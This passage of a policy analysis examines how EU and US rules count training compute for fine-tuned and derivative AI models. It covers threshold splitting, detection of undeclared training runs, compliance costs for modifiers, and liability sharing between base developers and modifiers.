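The result therefore depends on the meaning of "on behalf of", which the guidelines don't define. Useful evidence would include the contract, who paid for the computing, who owns the new weights and whose name is on the product. The Commission mentions only control over the weights, which is informative if one company keeps them on its own servers, but not if the model is open-weight, because then both companies have a copy.

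The guidelines don't mention corporate groups either. A subsidiary that trains its parent's model for a product the parent sells is fairly clearly acting on the parent's behalf. This is less clear for a sister company with its own product and budget. A drafter could settle this by treating companies under common control as one modifier.

Formal consortia are easier to deal with because the Commission usually regards the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, as the provider responsible for the combined training. This doesn't help when companies train a model in turn without a formal consortium and each release their own version.

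California's SB 53 counts affiliates only when adding up revenue to decide whether a frontier developer is "large". Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used. Suppose one subsidiary of a group trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but if only a company's own compute counts, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, so the group's revenue is irrelevant. New York's RAISE Act has the same gap.

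California could close this gap by applying the phrase "together with its affiliates" to compute as well as revenue. The state's Department of Technology could recommend this change in its yearly review, which includes the definition of a large frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Adding "or anyone acting on its behalf" would also cover contractors.

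SB 1047 handled this kind of split better in one respect, because the original developer's duties extended to derivatives. If two companies had each fine-tuned a covered model with 2 × 10^25 operations, both would have stayed below the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25, but the original developer would still have been responsible for the resulting model.

### Designation without a compute figure

Even if the compute rules miss a general-purpose model, the European Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

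The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider. Not notifying is therefore riskier than notifying and contesting the classification.

Designation would only partly solve the problem of the four companies. The Commission first has to learn that the model exists, and designation determines the model's class but not who its provider is. Company 4 could accept that its model belongs in the systemic-risk class and still argue that it isn't the provider. A provision stating that whoever places a designated model on the market is its provider would avoid that dispute.

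### How likely deliberate splitting is

There seems to be no documented case of companies dividing up training to stay below a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos present their example as a hypothetical. Erben and colleagues consider a different kind of split, in which a developer combines several trained models into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of them, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that this could hide compute but found no evidence that it would become common. If it did become common, they would consider adding up the compute of all the models, which is closer to the Commission's rule.

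The lack of known cases is weak evidence that deliberate splitting between unrelated companies is unlikely, because the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 and a split would be hard to notice. A stronger argument is that every company in the chain would need its own reason to release a version, and the first developer would be handing its work to possible competitors. The largest developers also have little to gain, because raising a model from just below 10^25 FLOP to 10^26 would take nine modifiers, each adding less than one third of the compute already used.

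Handing over a model can also reduce its quality. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and returning to larger ones for the next stage can undo some of what the model has learned. This loss is often acceptable, as Moonshot's second large run on Kimi K2 shows. Money isn't much of an obstacle either, since all four modifications in the chain would cost about $5 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Splitting is more plausible within a corporate group or between close partners, which can coordinate easily and keep the benefits.

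Ordinary development produces the same pattern much more often. Cursor's Composer 2 was trained in several stages by two companies, but each model along the way had its own users, and Cursor's share of the training was so far above the one-third threshold that splitting it did not avoid any requirements.

A checker who suspects a common plan could look for an agreement or shared budget that predates the first stage, intermediate models that nobody used, and additional training that repeatedly stops just below a limit. None of these signs proves a common plan. For example, a company that knows the limit may have a good reason to stay under it.

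A rule that adds up training regardless of motive is easier to apply than one that requires proof of intent. It will also cover many companies that were only developing a model in the usual way, so the duty it triggers should be light, such as notifying the regulator. Intent could still matter when the regulator sets a fine.

### Undeclared training runs

All of these rules depend on someone declaring each training run. Erben and colleagues distinguish between providers who report too little compute and those who don't report a run at all. They recommend that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and that employees have protected channels for reporting violations.

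Comparing a hardware-based estimate of training compute with one based on the model's design helps detect under-reporting. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But a provider could invent consistent figures for both. The comparison also can't reveal a missing ancestor model, since both estimates would leave out that model's training run.

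Cloud companies could provide an independent check, because their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. If a customer uses several cloud companies, each one's records cover only part of its compute, so the regulator would have to combine them. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to these records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which model providers ask their cloud company for the records as proof of compliance.

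Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks have to identify theirs to prevent money laundering. These checks could cover who ultimately owns each customer, which would help reveal when two apparently independent modifiers belong to the same group.

A map of large computing clusters would be less useful for split training. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. Company 4 in the chain could do its training in two months with about 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a cluster with about 1% of the threshold capacity. A map detailed enough to include it would also include many clusters that train nothing of interest to the regulator.

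Test scores reflect all of a model's training, including undeclared stages. If company 4 reported only its own 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, its model might look surprisingly capable for that amount. But a few hundred well-chosen examples can also raise scores sharply, so a surprising score is a reason to ask about the model's ancestors, not evidence of a hidden run.

Monitoring built into the chips could in principle detect both kinds of violation, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology isn't available yet and would need worldwide cooperation. The AI Act already protects whistleblowers by applying the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. Employees may also know whether two companies planned their training stages together, which neither chip logs nor test scores would show.

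## What each accounting rule costs developers of derivatives

Even a light duty, such as notification, can be expensive overall if it applies to everyone who modifies a model. The cost of a counting rule therefore depends on how many derivatives there are, who makes them and how much training they add.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026), which summarises an August report by Hugging Face. By late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3.19 million. About 86% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

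Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular base. According to Constellation Research, the August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times the figure for Llama, and 82,506 of Google's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out the discrepancy and notes that Alibaba also runs its own distribution site, which may explain part of it.

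Many of these derivatives involved no training. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. If the total includes all of these conversions, they make up 19% of it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes such conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. By its count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama.

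None of these counts includes compute, so the typical size of a modification has to be inferred. Passing one third of Qwen2.5-14B's training compute would take about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $370,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. Very few of the 200 or so people who upload a Qwen derivative each day can have spent that much. Heim and Koessler's figure of 1% comes mostly from well-known models, and a typical upload is probably closer to s1, which added 0.0003%.

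Many developers of derivatives are not companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 34% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 went to models by users with no known affiliation, and another 24% to models by international or online groups. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. A duty on every derivative would apply to all these groups and individuals.

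### Counting only the pretraining

Heim and Koessler would exempt them all by counting only pretraining compute. Besides the burden on each developer, they note that measuring every fine-tuned version would greatly increase the number of regulated parties. Based on 2026 figures, if every new Qwen derivative came with a report, the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would receive five or six reports per employee per day for the Qwen family alone.

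This argument is much stronger against a low threshold than a high one. Among models of known size, those above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads, according to Wallstreetcn. Almost no hobbyists would have to report if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, because they mostly modify small models.

Heim and Koessler would take into account what fine-tuning can add when setting the threshold. They also want capability tests to include fine-tuning and other enhancements, so that the tests show the most the base model can do. Minor variants would then need no tests of their own. The developer would repeat the tests periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounted to a new model family. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a test of this kind by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible.

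They also argue that regulators should attach only cheap requirements to crude measures and save expensive requirements for better measures. A cumulative count, which adds up several kinds of training, is an even cruder measure than pretraining compute. By this reasoning, it could justify asking a modifier to notify the regulator, but not requiring a full safety programme.

Heim and Koessler's proposal works best when pretraining takes nearly all the compute, which was a safer assumption in 2024. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the compute for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Cursor supplied about three quarters of the compute for Composer 2, partly in continued pretraining. It is unclear whether Heim and Koessler would count the continued pretraining. If they didn't, a developer could stay below a threshold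 by moving more of its training into later stages. The base developer also can't fully test in advance for a modification as large as Cursor's, because it doesn't have the modifier's data.

### The case for a cumulative count

Suppose one company trains a model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a competitor reaches the same total by adding 2.8 × 10^24 to an open model trained with 9.2 × 10^24. If the two models are equally capable, there is no safety reason to test one and not the other. A rule that counts only each company's own compute would put the heavier duties on the company that trained from scratch, although both sell the same thing.

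The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have made the competitor in this example responsible for the finished model. Hacker and Holweg support that clause because it stops companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. They would also presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has similar capabilities, regardless of its own training compute. The two positions are consistent, because someone who cares only about capability has no reason to distinguish between a model that inherits another's weights and one that learns to imitate its answers.

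The weakness of this position is that two models with the same cumulative total may not be equally capable. In the upcycling and expansion experiments, the total ranged from half to more than three times the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

Small developers normally stay below a high compute threshold because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. A cumulative count also removes this protection for derivatives of open models, because it includes compute that someone else paid for. If a developer spends $7,000 fine-tuning a base model that cost $84 million to train, the count includes all $84 million worth of compute.

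### The case for counting only the modifier's work

People who defend an incremental count or a fraction test base their argument on what each party did and can know. A modifier can describe the data it added, but usually not the data used to train the base model. Getting that information has become harder, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with disclosed training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. A rule that made modifiers document the whole model would often require information they cannot get.

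Hacker and Holweg add an economic argument for placing duties on the developers of base models. In their view, the law should usually place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is often the base developer, who knows the model best. If the base developer fixes a problem, thousands of companies that build on the model don't have to.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modifier changed a model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove a model's safeguards or greatly improve its mathematics, but it would count as almost nothing under either an incremental count or a fraction test.

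Much of this disagreement is about which duty is in question. Anyone who has the finished model can test it, so it is reasonable to base a testing duty on the cumulative compute count. Only the company that ran a training stage can describe its data, so a documentation duty should depend on the compute added in that stage. The EU already divides duties in roughly this way for modifiers who become providers. It is harder to decide who pays for testing when a small company modifies a very capable model.

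### One start-up and two bases

Suppose a start-up can afford 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about $70,000. It is choosing between a small open base model, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^23 FLOP), and a frontier-size one, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP). Its budget would pay for training the small model on another 5.6 trillion tokens or the large one on another 33 billion.

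The table shows the start-up's duties under each rule. "Ordinary" and "systemic-risk" refer to the EU's two sets of duties, and the first two rows use the EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Small base | Frontier-size base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, base developer responsible | None | None |
| Cumulative count, modifier responsible | Ordinary (3 × 10^23) | Systemic-risk (1.201 × 10^26) |
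| Incremental count, AI Office draft | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Incremental count, SB 1047 | None | None |
| Fraction test, one third | Ordinary (50%) | None (0.08%) |

Under the AI Office draft, the start-up has ordinary duties for both base models because 10^23 FLOP is above the draft's fixed threshold for those duties and below its fixed threshold for systemic-risk duties.

The cumulative count and the one-third test favour opposite choices of base model. Under a cumulative count, the start-up would have to run a safety programme meant for the largest AI companies if it chose the frontier-size base, even though its own training added less than 0.1% to the total. Under the one-third test, it would have paperwork only for the weaker model.

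That result looks backwards if the aim is to find dangerous models, but it makes sense if the aim is to record who trained what. The start-up does half as much training on the small model as the original developer did, so there is a lot to document. It adds very little to the large model, and the original developer has already assessed the risks, or should have. The ordinary duties are also fairly light, especially if the start-up releases its model under an open-source licence.

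### What each rule encourages

If the cumulative count gave a start-up systemic-risk duties for any derivative above 10^25 FLOP, the start-up might avoid them by choosing a weaker base model, well below that threshold, or by paying for access to a closed model and changing only the prompts. The largest AI companies would lose little, because they already have safety staff. The small companies that gain most from free frontier-size models would be the first to give them up. Most of this effect comes from the duties rather than the counting, and it would largely disappear if the start-up only had to send a notification.

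An incremental count encourages companies to build on other people's models. A company with a budget of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could train a model from scratch, or it could spend the same amount on further training an open base model that took as much compute to train. The second option should usually give it a better model, and its duties would be the same. This is partly a loophole, but it also avoids wasting money and electricity on repeating another company's training run.

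The one-third test allows more training as the base gets larger. The start-up could train the small base with up to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, costing about $47,000, without becoming a provider. On the frontier-size base, it could use up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, costing about $28 million. That is four times the compute at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. Only a large company could use an allowance that large, so the test most helps rich companies that modify large models.

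Developers who want others to build on their models have a reason to publish their training compute, because under the Commission's substitute values, a modifier who can't find out or estimate that figure may face a much lower limit. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tuning has become concentrated on models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. If those five developers published the figure for every model, most modifiers would never need the substitute values.

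A developer well below 10^25 FLOP also has a small incentive to exaggerate its compute. It could use the 30% margin of error to round its figure up, which would give its users a larger allowance without any downside for the developer. A developer close to the threshold has the opposite incentive, because a higher figure could put its model in the systemic-risk class.

### Sharing duties along the chain

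Hacker, a legal scholar, and Holweg, who studies operations management, think compute should be only half of the test. They keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", in which the modifier considers who could be affected by the change and how badly. If the scan shows a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. They take the idea from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

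Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan also covers changes that need no training. Hacker and Holweg give the example of connecting a model to a collection of documents, which raises no major new risk if the documents are an ordinary company archive but might if they are a nuclear regulator's files.

They would also replace the EU's all-or-nothing duties with two tracks. A company that makes a substantial modification would evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. A company that makes a minor one would do the scan, keep a record and answer in court for any harm. Small companies could use templates and codes of conduct to do this more cheaply, but would be just as liable for harm.

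The base developer would also test its model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would repeat those tests on its own version and add tests for its particular use. Differences in the results would show what the modification changed. To make this possible, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified base models and a register of modified ones. If a base developer didn't submit its model, a new law could presume it was at fault when a derivative caused harm, unless it proved otherwise.

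Liability would depend on the same comparison. Say an insurer uses a modified chatbot to decide who is eligible for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model also does this, its developer is ultimately responsible, and the modifier can recover from the developer any damages it has paid. If only the modified version does it, the modifier is responsible. If both contributed to the harm, an injured person could claim the full amount from either.

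Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in parts they didn't change. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Other harms, such as defamation, fall under national law.

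This could make the compute threshold matter in court. Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to share a definition, so that a new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. If courts accepted this but relied only on the one-third test, an injured person usually could not sue a developer as a manufacturer over a small modification. They would have to sue under national law, which normally requires proof of fault, and would lose the directive's easier rules for proving defects in machine-learning products. The consequence scan would avoid this problem because a risky modification would count however small it was.

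The modifier carries out the scan and has an interest in finding nothing. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning made models misbehave unexpectedly, and a scan that looks at the data and the intended use could easily miss that. They also treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as generally substantial, so a hobbyist who spent a few dollars on it would need test results to avoid becoming a provider.

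Comparative testing is the more convincing part of the proposal. It measures the change directly, anyone with both sets of weights can do it, and the result would be useful to both courts and regulators. For closed models, it depends on the original developer keeping the old version available.

### What the objections changed

The EU's final text is much more favourable to modifiers than the AI Office draft. The Commission dropped the clause that the industry submission had objected to, raised the limits for most modifiers, and accepted less accurate estimates. The draft allowed approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, and the final margin is 30%. The Commission hasn't said which comments persuaded it, so it is hard to tell how much any one submission mattered.

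Objections to California's SB 1047 came largely from developers who publish open weights. They complained that the bill would hold them responsible for derivatives they couldn't control. The final text exempted small modifiers but left the original developer partly responsible for derivatives, so publishers of large models gained less from the changes.

There is little evidence that companies have changed their plans because of a rule on derivatives. The closest example is TNG's warning to EU users of its merged model R1T2, although under the compute tests, they had little reason to stop using it. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore deter people more than the rules do.

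Model uploads do not appear to have slowed. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026 and about 2,600 a day from then until late October, after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun. This would be expected if hardly any developers come near the one-third threshold. Upload counts don't show whether a few companies with large budgets chose a different base model or stayed out of the EU, which are the decisions the rules are most likely to affect.

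### If the base developer is out of reach

All of these rules rely on somebody the regulator can question or fine. For many derivatives, the base developer is in China. Wallstreetcn reports that most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, some by training and others only by compression or conversion. A base developer with no office, customers or assets in the EU can ignore a fine. The Commission could restrict access to the model in the EU, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

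This is a serious problem for Heim and Koessler's approach, which relies on the base developer to test its model with enhancements applied. It also weakens Hacker and Holweg's proposal, because a presumption of fault has little effect on a company outside the reach of European courts. Critics can fairly say that no way of counting operations will fix this.

The counting rule still affects which companies a regulator can hold responsible. If the base developer is out of reach, the modifier may be the only one left in the chain. That is a good argument for giving modifiers of very capable models some duty, even if they added little compute. It doesn't justify asking them to document the base developer's training run in another country, but they can test the finished model and state which base they used.

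Regulators could also test the most popular base models themselves. They don't need the developer's permission because the weights are public, and one set of tests on a popular Qwen model would be useful to everyone who builds on it. Some Chinese developers also have business abroad to protect. Alibaba promotes its open models through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to TNW, so regulators where it sells cloud computing have more influence over it than over a developer that only uploads model files.

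TNW also reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. If it imposed them, versions already downloaded would stay in use, but developers outside China would have to maintain them without updates or documentation from the companies that trained them.
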